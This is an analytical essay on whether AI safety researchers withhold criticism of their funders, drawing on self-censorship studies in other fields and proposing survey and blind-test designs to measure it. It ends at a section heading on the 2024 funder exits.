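Funders reject most applications, so the rejection of a critic's application is weak evidence of retaliation. The project may simply be worse than its competitors, which is roughly what Holden Karnofsky suggested in his reply to the anonymous authors.

A grantmaker's opinion of a critic can, however, affect their opinion of the critic's project. During the dispute over Cremer and Kemp's paper, one commenter thought it was hard to judge the quality of work without being influenced by opinions about its authors, even unrelated ones. A grantmaker could mark a critic down slightly without realizing it.

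Suppose a funder funds the top-scoring 30% of applications, and its staff mark critics down by a quarter of a standard deviation, a small penalty. About 22% of critics would succeed instead of 30%. The funder could honestly give an ordinary reason for every refusal, because every rejected project would have some weakness. An outsider would need roughly 470 applications from critics, and as many from similar applicants who had kept quiet, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. No AI safety funder is likely to have that many applications from known critics.

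The argument about ordinary refusals should reduce confidence that funders punish people, but it can't rule out a modest bias. It also doesn't account for people who decided not to publish or not to apply.

### The right to refuse

Even if a funder does turn down critics because it disagrees with them, it may be entitled to. Rubi, a commenter on Cremer and Kemp's paper, argued that funding is a privilege and that people who consistently make bad arguments should eventually lose it, especially if the arguments are harmful. Rubi was speaking generally, and said that publishing the paper did not justify cutting anyone's funding. Another participant pointed out that nobody expects a Christian foundation to ignore the Bible when it chooses grantees, or an animal rights foundation to fund people who don't care about animals. A reader of lukeprog's post about misconceptions of Open Philanthropy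 thought it generally unfair to criticize donors for declining work that conflicts with their values.

Someone replied with a useful distinction between a funder's starting assumption and its conclusions. A foundation might at first require only that researchers care about animals. But if its staff judge case by case whether a researcher cares enough, they may favour those who agree with the foundation about how best to help animals. The resulting studies would then tend to support what the foundation already believed, and it might mistake this for independent confirmation. An AI safety funder could make the same mistake by requiring only concern about catastrophe and then preferring people who share its views on Anthropic.

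The applicant's plans for the money also matter. Suppose a researcher has published an essay calling Coefficient Giving's AI strategy harmful.

- If she asks Coefficient for $50,000 to expand the essay and it refuses because it thinks she is wrong, it has declined to fund a view.
- If she asks for $50,000 to study how AI models represent information and it refuses because of the essay, it has penalized her for unrelated work.
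- If she asks for $50,000 towards her group's general costs, the case is less clear, because the group could use the money for either.

A funder's right to choose its grants plainly covers the first refusal and may legally cover the second. Grantees learn from the first only to look elsewhere for money to write essays against Coefficient, but they would all learn from the second to keep quiet.

SFF's withdrawal of its recommendation for John Wentworth resembles the second case in that SFF objected to his statements, not the quality of his project. A funder may reasonably limit whom it supports, but SFF has now shown grantees that they can lose a grant over what they say outside their work.

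Open Philanthropy seems to have been more tolerant, at least of disagreement about AI. Luke Muehlhauser wrote in 2024 that it had funded hundreds of people who had major disagreements with it, including about whether AI could cause a catastrophe at all. If his number is roughly right, a general penalty for dissent on AI is much less likely. However, he did not say how many of them had publicly criticized the funder or its donor.

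The argument that funders have a right to refuse applicants is a moral one, and it gives no reason to think that fewer grantees are afraid. If anything, grantees who believe a funder can legitimately reject them for their opinions have more reason to be careful about what they say.

### Other reasons to keep quiet

Some criticism would never appear even if money were no concern. A person who collected criticisms by approaching people at an EA conference in San Francisco suggested why those people hadn't written their own posts. They might be too busy or lazy, find writing hard, or not know whether they had spotted a real problem. They might also not want to be accountable for a criticism that turned out to be wrong or unpopular.

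Others expect a hostile reception. According to *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, someone posted a forum comment listing well-supported reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried, received many downvotes and eventually deleted it. Loyalty can also keep people quiet, since they may not want to embarrass a friend's organization or a movement they believe in.

One commenter there had written a left-wing critique of the movement but was "definitely not releasing it in the current climate". They feared that readers would lump it together with the anonymous authors' work and that opponents would use it in bad faith. This is first-hand evidence of self-censorship, but the commenter did not mention funding.

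Some critics also write privately because they think it will do more good. One of the 31 winning entries in the 2022 contest was a private critique that Sempere sent directly to the organization concerned. The judges encouraged him to publish it within a year if the organization had not addressed its main claims. Anyone who counts only public posts will miss such criticism and overestimate self-censorship.

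But people with other worries can also worry about money. A forum user who had often criticized parts of the movement said he had spoken to lots of people who didn't find longtermism particularly plausible but had concluded that it wasn't smart to say so. He thought they were rational, because the few funders in that area were closely connected and a critic had little to gain.

Several small worries can together keep someone silent even if none of them would alone. The director from the earlier examples values publishing a criticism at $10,000 and has a $200,000 grant at stake. Suppose the director would pay $4,000 to avoid a week of hostile comments and sees a 4% chance of losing the grant, which adds an expected cost of $8,000. The total is $12,000, so the director says nothing. The director would publish if either worry were absent, because the cost would be $8,000 without the hostile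 comments and $4,000 without the risk to the grant.

The funder therefore isn't to blame for all of this silence, though the nasty comments are no reason to dismiss its part. Other causes should lower estimates of how much silence is due to money alone, but they don't show how many people would speak if they stopped worrying about their grants.

### Compared with what?

Researchers who leave grant-funded work usually join a university, a company or a government, where they may not be any freer. Company employees have bosses, and academics need jobs, promotions and grants. A critic with a blog called *Ineffective Altruism* wrote in 2023 that effective altruists had treated him with more openness and tolerance than many other communities he belonged to, including highly educated ones, and regularly invited him to speak at conferences because of his criticism. He also said that he had sometimes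 been frightened and could not speak for other kinds of critics.

The anonymous authors accepted that most intellectual communities probably prefer shallow critiques to deep ones. They thought the problem was particularly large in effective altruism, but the extract includes no comparison with another field to support this.

If 20% of grantees withhold criticism, the problem among grantees is no smaller even if 40% of AI company employees do the same. But the comparison does affect how people should respond, because a researcher who gave up a grant for a job at Anthropic in order to speak more freely would probably be disappointed.

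It also matters whether everyone has to be careful about the same thing. A company researcher may avoid criticizing the company, and a civil servant may avoid criticizing the government, but each can criticize the other's employer. When one donor pays for most of the independent work in a field, nearly everyone doing that work has a reason to avoid the same subjects.

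## What have studies of self-censorship found among funded people in other fields?

Social scientists have studied self-censorship more systematically among other people who depend on outside money, including medical researchers, charities and think-tank analysts. The field most like AI safety is probably nuclear weapons policy, where a fairly small group of experts also works on a possible catastrophe and has few foundations to ask for money. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, one of only two large foundations active in nuclear weapons policy, announced it would stop funding the field. The Hewlett Foundation has also left. According to a publication of the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, both left because of a lack of measurable progress towards policy goals.

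### What donors admit

With fewer foundations funding their work, nuclear analysts rely more on governments and arms companies. In *No such thing as a free donation?*, Egeland and Pelopidas (2022) examined the published donors of 45 of the world's top-ranked think tanks on foreign policy and defence. They reported that all 45 took money from someone with an interest in keeping nuclear weapons. By their count, 58% received money from companies that make or maintain nuclear weapon systems, 91% from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, and 56% from both. These percentages imply that only 42 of the think tanks received money from either source. The other three may be among the nine that were part of such a government or formally linked to one.

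The definition was also very broad. It covered 39 countries, including every NATO member, so a small grant from Norway's foreign ministry would count. The result shows that these ties are common, but it doesn't show that they affect what anyone says.

In 2020 and 2021, Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed nine current or former analysts and four people who had managed grants. All but one or two of the analysts admitted to censoring themselves, most often by avoiding a topic altogether, and all nine thought self-censorship was a problem in their field. One analyst immediately answered "all the time" when asked whether they had ever avoided a topic because donors or managers would dislike it.

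Several analysts also described outright censorship. One former senior researcher resigned after a director cancelled their project, reportedly under pressure from its main funder. Another said their think tank had closed because its biggest donor, a government, withdrew over the think tank's critical work on deterrence. This analyst had since talked to people who worked in the ministry, but the account of the government's motive is still second-hand.

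The people who managed grants gave more unusual evidence, because funders rarely admit to wanting silence. One, who worked for a defence contractor, hoped recipients would think twice before contradicting the company's interests. A former foreign ministry official said the ministry's main deterrent was "the ability to deny opportunities for funding in the future". A former defence ministry official considered funding potential critics a good way to avoid a debate. No AI safety funder is known to have said anything like this.

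Nine analysts are too few to estimate a rate. Egeland and Pelopidas chose some at random and found others through earlier interviewees, and did not claim the group was representative. Even in a random sample, seven or eight out of nine would fit a true rate anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%. Egeland and Pelopidas explain in *Nuclear weapons stakeholders threaten independent analysis* that Pelopidas directs a research program that refuses money from nuclear stakeholders, and that Egeland works there. They are therefore independent of the donors they studied, but they also have some interest in showing that such money does harm.

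The analysts disagreed about whether having several donors helps. One thought it increased their freedom. Another said that donors with conflicting interests had made them weaken their arguments until everyone could accept them. A third felt safer because their main funder could not easily withdraw its money.

Egeland and Pelopidas concluded that donors influenced the debate mainly through selection, by choosing whom to fund, and only secondarily through fear. The donors they studied also differ from most AI safety donors. A missile maker loses business if governments decide they need fewer missiles, while Good Ventures does not obviously lose anything if a grantee shows that one of its safety strategies is wrong. The interviews are therefore better evidence about what money from AI companies might do than about grants from Coefficient Giving.

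### Self-censorship without a lost grant

Joanna Kempner, a sociologist, studied scientists whose funder had defended them. In July 2003 the US House of Representatives came within two votes of cancelling five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. Four funded research on sexual behaviour. That October a congressional staff member accidentally sent the NIH a much longer list of suspect projects by 157 researchers. A conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had written the list. The NIH reviewed and defended every grant on it, and none lost its funding.

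For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) interviewed 30 of the researchers involved in the controversy and then surveyed all 162. Of the 82 who replied, 51% said they had since removed potentially controversial words, such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange", from the titles and abstracts of NIH applications. One interviewee said they now described the people they studied as "women at risk" rather than sex workers.

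In another 24% of replies, researchers described larger changes, either reframing studies to make them less politically sensitive (7%) or dropping or not renewing them (17%). Four people changed careers. Two moved to research jobs with guaranteed salaries, one left the country, and one left academic research.

Only about a third of the respondents thought the controversy had made them less likely to get NIH money, although 55% thought the NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour. Kempner thinks they expected to keep their funding because they were censoring themselves. Asking them only whether they feared losing money would therefore have missed much of the self-censorship. An AI safety grantee who has already learned what to leave out might also sincerely report not being worried.

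Some of the advice to change wording came from NIH project officers. Most researchers considered the changes cosmetic, but one said that following the advice could mean doing a different project. An officer who suggests safer words may be trying to protect the applicant from Congress rather than suppress the research. It is unknown whether any of Open Philanthropy's program officers gave similar advice after Good Ventures' exits in 2024.

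Researchers always adapt proposals to a funder's priorities, so Kempner counted a change as self-censorship only if the researcher attributed it to the controversy. But the researchers were recalling decisions from two or three years earlier, and she acknowledged that the study could not show that the controversy had caused those decisions.

The 80 people who did not reply could also change the result considerably. About 42 respondents had removed words, so the rate for all 162 people would be 26% if none of the 80 had done so and 75% if all of them had. Three people declined to take part because they feared someone might subpoena the data, while eight were enthusiastic about the study, so the bias could run in either direction.

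The attack also encouraged some people. Ten percent of respondents felt pride at being on the list, and another 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. But even those who said the controversy had strengthened their commitment censored themselves in some ways. A public critic of an AI safety funder could likewise be holding something back.

Like AI safety grantees, these scientists have one funder that is hard to replace. They told Kempner that only federal grants could support projects as large as theirs, and all but eight of the respondents had already applied to the NIH again. However, they were disguising their research from hostile politicians rather than deciding whether to criticize the NIH.

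### Fear of colleagues

Researchers with secure salaries may still worry about their colleagues. For *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024), Clark and colleagues interviewed 41 professors in 2021 and used the interviews to design a survey, which 470 professors completed. The survey covered ten conclusions that many psychologists consider taboo. For each conclusion, some professors were completely certain that it was true and others that it was false.

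Professors who were more confident that the taboo conclusions were true reported more self-censorship. This could mislead others about what the profession believes. Suppose 40 out of 100 professors privately accept a conclusion and 60 reject it. If 60% of those who accept it keep quiet, but only 20% of those who reject it do, then 16 people defend the conclusion in public and 48 oppose it. Support among those who speak is 25%, though 40% of all the professors accept the conclusion. The same could happen in AI safety if people who doubt a funder's strategy are quieter than people who like it.

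According to Times Higher Education's *Psychologists self-censoring 'taboo' beliefs, survey finds* (2024), most of the psychology professors surveyed held back their views, fearing, among other things, abuse, ostracism and a greater chance of being fired. Yet *Psychology professors often self-censor on controversial topics, study finds* (Dolan, 2024) reports that they broadly agreed that academic freedom deserves protection. Professors can evidently approve of open debate and still not trust one another to tolerate it, much as *Doing EA Better* treated funders as sincere but did not rely on their promises.

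The survey is only moderately relevant to funders, because the psychologists reported fears about colleagues, students or employers, and many professors have tenure, which a researcher on a one-year grant does not. It is more relevant to reputational pressure, since Carla Zoe Cremer also described losing friends and collaborators rather than grants.

*Silencing Dissent* (Maddison, Denniss and Hamilton, 2004) reports that nearly half of the Australian social scientists surveyed said they were reluctant to publish contentious results, especially results critical of the institutions that paid for their research. Academics who take grants from AI companies could face a similar choice, but the social scientists were surveyed at a time of widespread concern about academic freedom in their universities.

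### Australian charities and their governments

*Silencing Dissent* reported on a survey of non-governmental organizations (NGOs) that took part in public debate. The Australia Institute, a think tank, invited about 750 of them by email and received 290 replies, a response rate of about 39%. About three quarters of those that replied had some government funding. The researchers phoned 20 respondents chosen at random, and all confirmed that they had answered on behalf of their organizations.

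Ninety percent of respondents agreed that dissenting organizations and individuals risked losing government funding. A smaller share, 57%, said their own funding agreement at least rarely restricted their ability to comment on government policy, and only 14% said it did so "often" or "always". Among organizations that the government funded fully, the figures were 72% and 21%.

Between 21% and 28% of funded organizations, depending on the type of funding, said that their funding agreement limited public comment. For example, three women's organizations had contracts that required written approval before they could publish material produced under the agreement. Obeying such a clause, like obeying Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI, is not self-censorship in the usual sense. Other organizations had no such clause but were careful anyway. One respondent reported being "obliquely" warned about publishing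 critical views.

In *Is dissent being silenced in Australia?*, Andrew Norton (2007) thought the report exaggerated how much dissent was suppressed. He pointed out that 58% of the respondents said their main messages were often critical of the federal government, and that most thought they had become better at getting their message across. He also objected that a later summary of the survey gave no example in which criticism was clearly a major factor in an NGO losing funding.

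The accusations of retaliation in the original report come from the organizations affected. The chairman of National Shelter, a housing group that lost its funding after 23 years, blamed the minister's inability to accept criticism. Another respondent said that an umbrella organization had surveyed people about a federal department's restructuring, and that the department had refused in writing to deal with it as a result. The report does not reproduce that letter, which would be strong evidence of a penalty, though of lost access rather than lost money.

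Norton's figures don't rule out self-censorship either, since an organization can criticize the government every week and still leave out the criticism that would annoy it most. But they show that widespread fear can exist alongside a lot of public criticism. The open disputes on the EA Forum are therefore weak evidence that AI safety grantees are unafraid.

The survey's successor, *Civil Voices* (2017), by Maddison and Carson, drew 1,462 replies. The share who thought dissenters risked a funding cut fell to 69%, according to Pro Bono Australia's *Advocacy Under Threat as NFPs Engage in Self-Silencing*. The share who thought the government pressured NGOs to align their statements with its policy fell from 74% to 53%. In *Three reasons Australians should be concerned that NGOs' voices are not being heard*, the researchers called these findings "less bleak" than those of 2004.

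Even so, they concluded that NGOs were now silencing themselves out of fear for their funding. Forty percent of respondents linked airing dissent to a threat to their right to receive tax-deductible donations. Losing that right could cost an organization money from private donors as well as from the government.

The third survey, *Voices for Change* (Maddison, 2023), found still more optimism after a change of government. Of its 401 respondents, 79% thought their advocacy on federal policy had become more successful in the past five years. However, most government-funded immigration and refugee organizations still worried that advocacy might put their funding at risk.

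If the three groups of respondents were comparable, the surveys would show that fear can fall when a funder behaves differently. But different organizations may have answered each time, and far fewer replied to the third survey than to the second. Maddison speculated that fewer replied because fewer were anxious. If so, anxious organizations are more likely to answer such surveys, which would inflate the fear reported in all three.

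### Counting activity instead of fear

The main contrary evidence comes from research on what funded organizations do. Chaves, Stephens and Galaskiewicz (2004), in *Does Government Funding Suppress Nonprofits' Political Activity?*, studied nonprofits whose main purpose is not advocacy, such as religious organizations and social service agencies. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2004), the study cast doubt on a prediction by critics of President George W. Bush's plan to pay religious groups for social services. The critics had predicted that the groups would become afraid to criticize the government. Later researchers have cited the study as evidence that government money can even encourage political activity.

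Chaves and colleagues provide good evidence against the idea that funding makes nonprofits withdraw from politics, but weaker evidence about whether nonprofits withhold criticism of the funder. Funded nonprofits may stay politically active partly because their managers lobby to keep the money coming. A homeless shelter that asks its city council for a bigger budget is politically active, but it hasn't criticized anyone. Similarly, AI safety grantees could publish more blog posts and policy papers while still rarely criticizing their main donor.

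By contrast, among NGOs in the European Union's lobbying register, those that got a larger share of their budget from governments spent less on lobbying. This is only an association, and lobbying spending does not measure criticism.

A Swedish survey from 2012 and 2013 asked about self-censorship much more directly. It asked civil society organizations, most of them involved in social welfare, whether they held back criticism of the state and municipalities to avoid jeopardizing their funding. Among 2,678 organizations, only 2.2% agreed, and more than 90% strongly disagreed.

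Many of the Swedish organizations had little public funding to lose, since almost half received no municipal money and over 70% received none from the state. Swedes also expect such organizations to criticize the authorities, so admitting to silence would be embarrassing. The researchers suspected that self-censorship was more common than they had found. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that everyone with a government grant is afraid.

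The Swedish researchers also found that the odds of admitting to holding back were about four and a half times as high among organizations that considered municipal support important as among those that did not. The actual share of public money in the budget made no significant difference. This fits the earlier arithmetic about expected losses, but the estimate is not very precise because only about 60 organizations admitted to holding back.

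### From 2% to 90%

The surveys produced very different percentages, partly because they asked about different things.

| Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish civil society organizations, 2012–13 | Holding back criticism to protect public funding | 2.2% |
| Australian NGOs, 2004 | Own funding agreement often or always restricts comment | 14% |
| US scientists, 2006 | Dropping or not renewing studies | 17% |
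| US scientists, 2006 | Removing controversial words from applications | 51% |
| Australian NGOs, 2004 | Own funding agreement restricts comment at least rarely | 57% |
| Australian NGOs, 2017 | Dissenters risk a funding cut | 69% |
| Australian NGOs, 2004 | Dissenters risk a funding cut | 90% |

If AI safety had 200 grantees, the Swedish rate would mean that about four were censoring themselves, and the rate at which the US scientists removed words would mean about 102. Neither would be a reasonable estimate, because the Swedish question required an organization to admit failing at something the public expected of it, and many scientists regarded changing a few words as harmless. The two highest figures measure beliefs about the risks to dissenters in general, not how many respondents had kept quiet.

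The most consistent finding is fear, which seems to arise even without proven retaliation. Kempner found it in a case where no one lost a grant. In the Australian and nuclear cases, people who had lost money or a project blamed a funder's dislike of criticism, but the researchers lacked the internal records needed to establish whether they were right. The evidence in AI safety is roughly similar.

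The studies also relied mostly on people's own accounts of what they had left unsaid. Kempner wanted to check whether funding for research on sexuality had fallen, but she could not simply search the NIH's database for the relevant words, because the researchers had removed them. A search for critical words in AI safety grantees' publications could fail for the same reason.

The funders also differed. Most of the people surveyed depended on governments, which answer to voters and courts and whose policies many NGOs exist to criticize. None of these surveys asked a private foundation's grantees about criticizing that foundation. Grantees might be more afraid of private donors, who can turn them down without explanation. But AI safety grantees seldom need to criticize Coefficient Giving to do their jobs, so many may never have had to decide whether to keep quiet about it.

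## How could self-censorship among AI safety grantees be measured?

No published survey seems to have asked AI safety grantees whether they hold back criticism of their funders. Several surveys have covered related subjects, including trust in Open Philanthropy, pressure from employers, and what people think their colleagues believe.

### What surveys have already asked

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* comes closest to a test of pluralistic ignorance. In 2024 AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and 250 EAs. It aimed to recruit alignment researchers who then had grants, though some respondents worked for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Respondents rated statements of the form "I think X" and later rated "I think the community believes X".

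The two sets of answers often differed. Most of the alignment researchers did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, but they thought most of their colleagues did. Only about 25% of the EAs agreed that the movement should focus mainly on longtermist causes, but the group predicted that more than 40% would.

AE Studio noticed that the best-funded causes were closer to what EAs thought other EAs wanted than to what they wanted themselves. AE Studio suggested that people had mistaken the priorities of funders like Open Philanthropy for the community's. If so, a funder can create pluralistic ignorance without frightening anyone, by making one opinion look more popular than it is.

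The alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey predicted their colleagues' ranking of research directions very accurately, so they don't misjudge one another about everything. The respondents were volunteers who had seen a forum post, and a commenter pointed out that in other survey data, highly engaged EAs gave longtermist causes strong priority. If the volunteers were unusual, their predictions may have been accurate for the movement even though they didn't match the sample.

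The EA Survey, which Rethink Priorities runs, asks people how satisfied they are with the community and, as *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2025) reports, which causes they favour. In 2024 it also asked how comfortable people felt telling others they were involved in EA, and 53% answered above the midpoint of the scale. That question is about embarrassment in front of outsiders, which is quite different from fear of people within EA.

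A smaller survey in the winter of 2023–24 did mention funders (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024, *Updates on community health survey results*). Most of the 398 respondents trusted Open Philanthropy, though somewhat less than in late 2022. Some who explained why they were dissatisfied with EA complained about the centralization of funding. But a person can trust a funder to spend its money well and still be afraid to criticize it, and the published results don't show whether anyone had kept quiet.

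Vasco Grilo asked more directly about dissent in an open poll in early 2024, *How much pressure do you feel against externally expressing...*, but he asked about pressure from employers. Saulius Šimčikas, a researcher, had said that managers at Rethink Priorities told him off for writing in an email to Open Philanthropy that EAs should not fund many wild animal welfare researchers. If his account is right, his employer restricted what he could tell a funder, whether or not the funder would have minded. A survey only about fear of funders would miss this kind of pressure.

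The poll drew 12 replies. Five people reported extreme pressure, but at least three of them worked outside EA: one for the British government, one as a lawyer and one for a large retailer. Two people reported no pressure at all. Nobody could estimate a rate for AI safety from these replies.

In February 2026, organizers of a meeting of AI safety leaders asked attendees where the field should put more resources. According to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the 59 people who agreed to have their answers published most often chose advocacy and policy, and only 15% chose technical safety research. So leaders will give opinions on how the field should spend its money, at least without their names attached. But a commenter objected that the organizers had chosen people who already had similar beliefs. A survey of grantees has the same problem, because the funder chose them.

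### Which explanations can each method separate?

Grantees may be quiet about a funder because of retaliation, self-censorship, selection or honest agreement. No single method can separate all four.

| Method | What it can separate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| List experiment or randomized response | Self-censorship from sincere silence | Whether the fear is justified; whether sincere silence comes from selection or agreement |
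| Randomly naming a funder, a rival funder or a company | Fear of a particular target from a general dislike of criticizing | Whether the target would retaliate |
| Signed against anonymous opinions | Self-censorship and preference falsification from sincere opinion | Selection from honest agreement, unless people without grants also answer |
| Blind test of grantmakers | Retaliation from ordinary refusals; in another version, selection | Whether grantees are afraid |
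| Comparing grantees before and after a funder leaves | Earlier self-censorship from selection and honest agreement | Resentment over the lost money |

### Asking without a confession

A list experiment lets people report a sensitive act without admitting to it. A researcher randomly divides grantees into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I reviewed a paper this year" and "I changed jobs this year", and each person reports only how many are true. The other group sees the same statements and a fifth, "This year I decided not to publish a criticism of my funder because it might have cost me money." If someone in that group answers "two", the researcher can't tell whether the fifth statement is one of the two.

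The harmless statements should be true about equally often in both groups, so the fifth should account for any difference between the averages:

share who held back = mean count with the fifth statement − mean count without it.

If the means are 2.2 and 1.9, the estimate is 0.3, or 30%.

Disguising individual answers makes the estimate very imprecise. Suppose the counts have a standard deviation of 1 and each group has 150 people. The standard error is √(1/150 + 1/150), or about 0.115, so the 95% interval is about plus or minus 23 points. If the estimate were 30%, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 53%. Asking 16 people directly would be about as precise, if they all told the truth.

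Reducing the margin of error to 10 points would require nearly 770 people per group. AI safety may not have that many grantees who would answer. Manifund counts 226 AI safety grants by Coefficient Giving in 2025. If half of those grants each produced one respondent, the margin would be about 37 points. Surveying every grantee would still leave some error, because much of it comes from randomly splitting people whose counts already differ into groups.

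Giving every grantee two different lists would make the estimate more precise. Half the grantees see the sensitive statement on the first list and half see it on the second, so each list provides a separate estimate. If people's answers to the two lists are unrelated, averaging the estimates reduces the margin of error for 300 people from 23 percentage points to about 16. Each list should also include a statement that is true of few people, because anyone for whom all five statements are true has to report five, which reveals their answer to the sensitive one.

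The denominator should also include only grantees who had a criticism to make. If 30% of all grantees withheld a criticism but only half had one, then 60% of those who had one withheld it. Researchers could separately ask grantees whether they had found serious fault with their funder during the year, though some might be afraid to answer that too.

Randomized response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, protects people by adding chance to their answers. Each grantee privately rolls a ten-sided die. Those who roll 1 to 7 respond to the statement "I have held back criticism of my funder", and the rest respond to its opposite, "I have never held back criticism of my funder". Everyone answers "true" or "false" without revealing their roll.

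Let π be the share who held back, *p* the chance of getting the first statement and λ the share who answer "true". People who held back answer "true" to the first statement, and everyone else answers "true" to the second, so

λ = *p*π + (1 − *p*)(1 − π),

which gives

π = (λ + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1).

With *p* = 0.7 and λ = 0.42, π is 0.12/0.4, or 30%. The formula fails at *p* = 0.5, because the answers would then be pure noise.

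With 300 people the margin is about 14 points, much smaller than for a single list. Raising *p* to 0.8 would reduce it to about 9 points but protect people less. If 30% of grantees have held back, someone who answers "true" has a 50% chance of being one of them when *p* is 0.7, and a 63% chance when *p* is 0.8. A nervous grantee might find either figure too high.

Some people will therefore answer "false" whatever they roll. If a random 10% of the 300 did so, λ would fall from 0.42 to 0.378, and the estimate would fall from 30% to 19.5%. The most frightened people are the most likely to do this, so the real error could be larger.

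These methods can show that people are withholding criticism for fear of losing money, but not whether a funder would punish critics or why the remaining people have nothing critical to say.

### Who would answer?

Survey results also depend on who takes part. Moss, Elsey and Sleegers recruited some people by emailing earlier participants and others mostly through the EA Forum. Those not recruited by email were less satisfied and mentioned most kinds of complaint more often. A link titled "Are you afraid of your funder?" would probably attract the people with the strongest feelings about the subject. It would be better to draw names at random from funders' published grant lists and describe the survey as being about working conditions in general.

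Shortening a questionnaire might not be enough to get answers. Organizations outside the forum received a shorter version of Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey*, and only seven responses came back. *This is why people are reluctant to write on the EA Forum* drew 20 answers to an open question in four days. All 20 gave a reason for being reluctant or unable to write, but the question invited only such people, so the answers don't show how common reluctance is.

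People who have left the field are even harder to reach. A commenter on *FTX community response survey results* suggested that people who gave up on EA after FTX collapsed might not have answered the survey. A survey of current grantees would likewise miss those who grew tired of being careful about what they said and took jobs elsewhere.

Promising anonymity is also difficult in a small field. AE Studio's *Survey for alignment researchers* was anonymous, and its raw data was later published without names. Of the roughly 125 alignment researchers who responded, about 18% helped lead an organization and about one in ten was a woman. If women were equally common among leaders and other respondents, only about two respondents were women leading an organization. Anyone who knew the field could guess who they were. A researcher surveying grantees about funders should publish only totals and should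 not depend on any of those funders.

### Changing the name in the question

A researcher can separate fear of a funder from a general dislike of criticizing others by giving grantees the same hypothetical situation and randomly changing whom it concerns. For example, each grantee could imagine finding a serious, well-documented mistake by their largest funder, another AI safety funder or an AI company, and say whether they would publish the finding under their own name.

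Telling grantees in a survey that a mistake is real rules out honest agreement as a reason not to publish. Suppose 100 grantees read each version of the question, and 45% would publish if the mistake were their own funder's, 65% if it were another funder's and 75% if it were a company's. The 20-point difference between the two funders has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. It would suggest that grantees worry about their own grant in particular. If the figure were 45% for both funders, grantees might instead believe that funders talk to one another, or fear for their reputation in general.

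The version of the question about a company could name Anthropic for half the respondents and OpenAI for the other half. People with other funders should answer too, since some grantees may simply like Anthropic better. With only 50 respondents per company, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be close to 20 percentage points.

People may also claim in a questionnaire that they would speak more openly than they actually would in public. If they all exaggerate by about the same amount, the difference between the versions is still informative.

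### Signed and anonymous opinions

In another experiment, researchers would ask grantees a real question about strategy, such as whether Coefficient's biggest bet in AI safety is a mistake. They would tell a random half of the grantees beforehand that their answers will appear under their names, and the rest would answer anonymously.

The economists Morales and Samahita distinguish misstating an opinion from withholding it, so the experiment should let people skip the question. Suppose the results for 150 people in each group were as follows.

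| Answer | Anonymous | Signed |
|---|---|---|
| The bet is a mistake | 40% | 22% |
| The bet is not a mistake | 50% | 53% |
| No answer | 10% | 25% |

Public criticism is 18 points lower, with a margin of error of about 10 points. On the simplest reading, 15 of those points are people who fell silent and 3 are people who praised a bet they privately doubted. Such praise is preference falsification, but 3 points is far too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

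The signed group could be afraid of colleagues or future employers instead of the funder. To test this, the researcher could tell one group that only the funder will see their names and another that only fellow researchers will. A large drop in criticism in the first group would suggest that grantees fear the funder. The researcher would have to do what each group was told, so the funder would see some grantees' real opinions. Grantees would have to agree to that, and the most frightened would refuse.

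A researcher could ask grantees the same question in signed and anonymous surveys. If the answers were about the same, self-censorship on that question would be rare. To separate selection from honest agreement, the researcher would also have to survey, anonymously, equally qualified people whom the funder had rejected or who had never applied.

There is some evidence that anonymity affects the estimates people give. A respondent wrote under *Existential risk from AI survey results* that they had worried a high estimate of the danger would seem a bit weird. They gave their true estimate of 65% anyway because they believed the survey was anonymous, though they expected a number of reputable EAs to say only 10%. The respondent was afraid of looking odd, and no funder was involved, but a researcher who asked only for signed estimates might have got a lower number.

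Counting anonymous posts on a forum is a much poorer measure. A commenter under *The number of burner accounts is too damn high* worried about an information cascade, in which people claim that critics suffer, others then criticize anonymously, and their anonymity makes the claim look true and leads still more people to hide their names. The number of pseudonyms could then double with no change in how funders behave.

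### Testing the grantmakers

A blind test could establish whether funders retaliate against critics, which surveys of grantees can't do because grantees don't see how funders decide. A researcher would write realistic applications and, in a randomly chosen half, add a line to the applicant's record about an essay criticizing the funder. Grantmakers would score the applications without knowing what the test was about. Since nothing else would differ between the two halves, a lower average score for the applications that mention the essay would show a penalty for criticism.

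Scores give more information than a yes or no. Suppose 40 grantmakers each scored ten applications, half of them with the essay. If the 400 scores were fairly independent, the margin of error would be about 0.2 standard deviations, and most such experiments would detect a penalty of a quarter of a standard deviation. But 40 grantmakers would be a large part of the profession.

The test also needs both accurate and careless versions of the essay, including some that criticize a different organization. According to *Speak the truth, even if your voice trembles*, the best reason for refusing a critic is a serious failure of reasoning, which inaccurate criticism can reveal. If the funder marks down careless essays whichever organization they criticize, it is judging the applicant's reasoning, but if it marks down accurate essays only when they criticize the funder itself, it is retaliating.

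The same design can detect selection. The researcher would leave out the essay and change only whether the applicant's plan assumes that the funder's strategy is right. Lower scores for dissenting plans would show that the funder prefers applicants who agree with it, though the funder might think their projects are better.

The test raises serious ethical problems. At two hours each, 400 false applications would take 800 hours from people who already have too little time for real ones, and some real projects would get their money late or not at all. The test also deceives the grantmakers. If the researcher warned them, they would probably behave better than usual, and in such a small field they might notice they had never heard of the applicant.

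A funder could use real applications, rather than invented applicants, to test whether its staff are biased against critics. Two grantmakers would assess each application, one of them using a copy from which a clerk had removed any mention of public criticism. The staff would agree in advance that the funder might edit some of their files during the year to check for bias, without learning which files or which bias. This requires an extra assessment for each application and fails if the grantmaker with the edited copy already knows about the criticism, as would often happen with a well-known critic. It also tests only the staff, so it would miss cases where a donor with the final say refused a critic whom the staff had scored fairly.

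### A natural experiment with the 2024 exits

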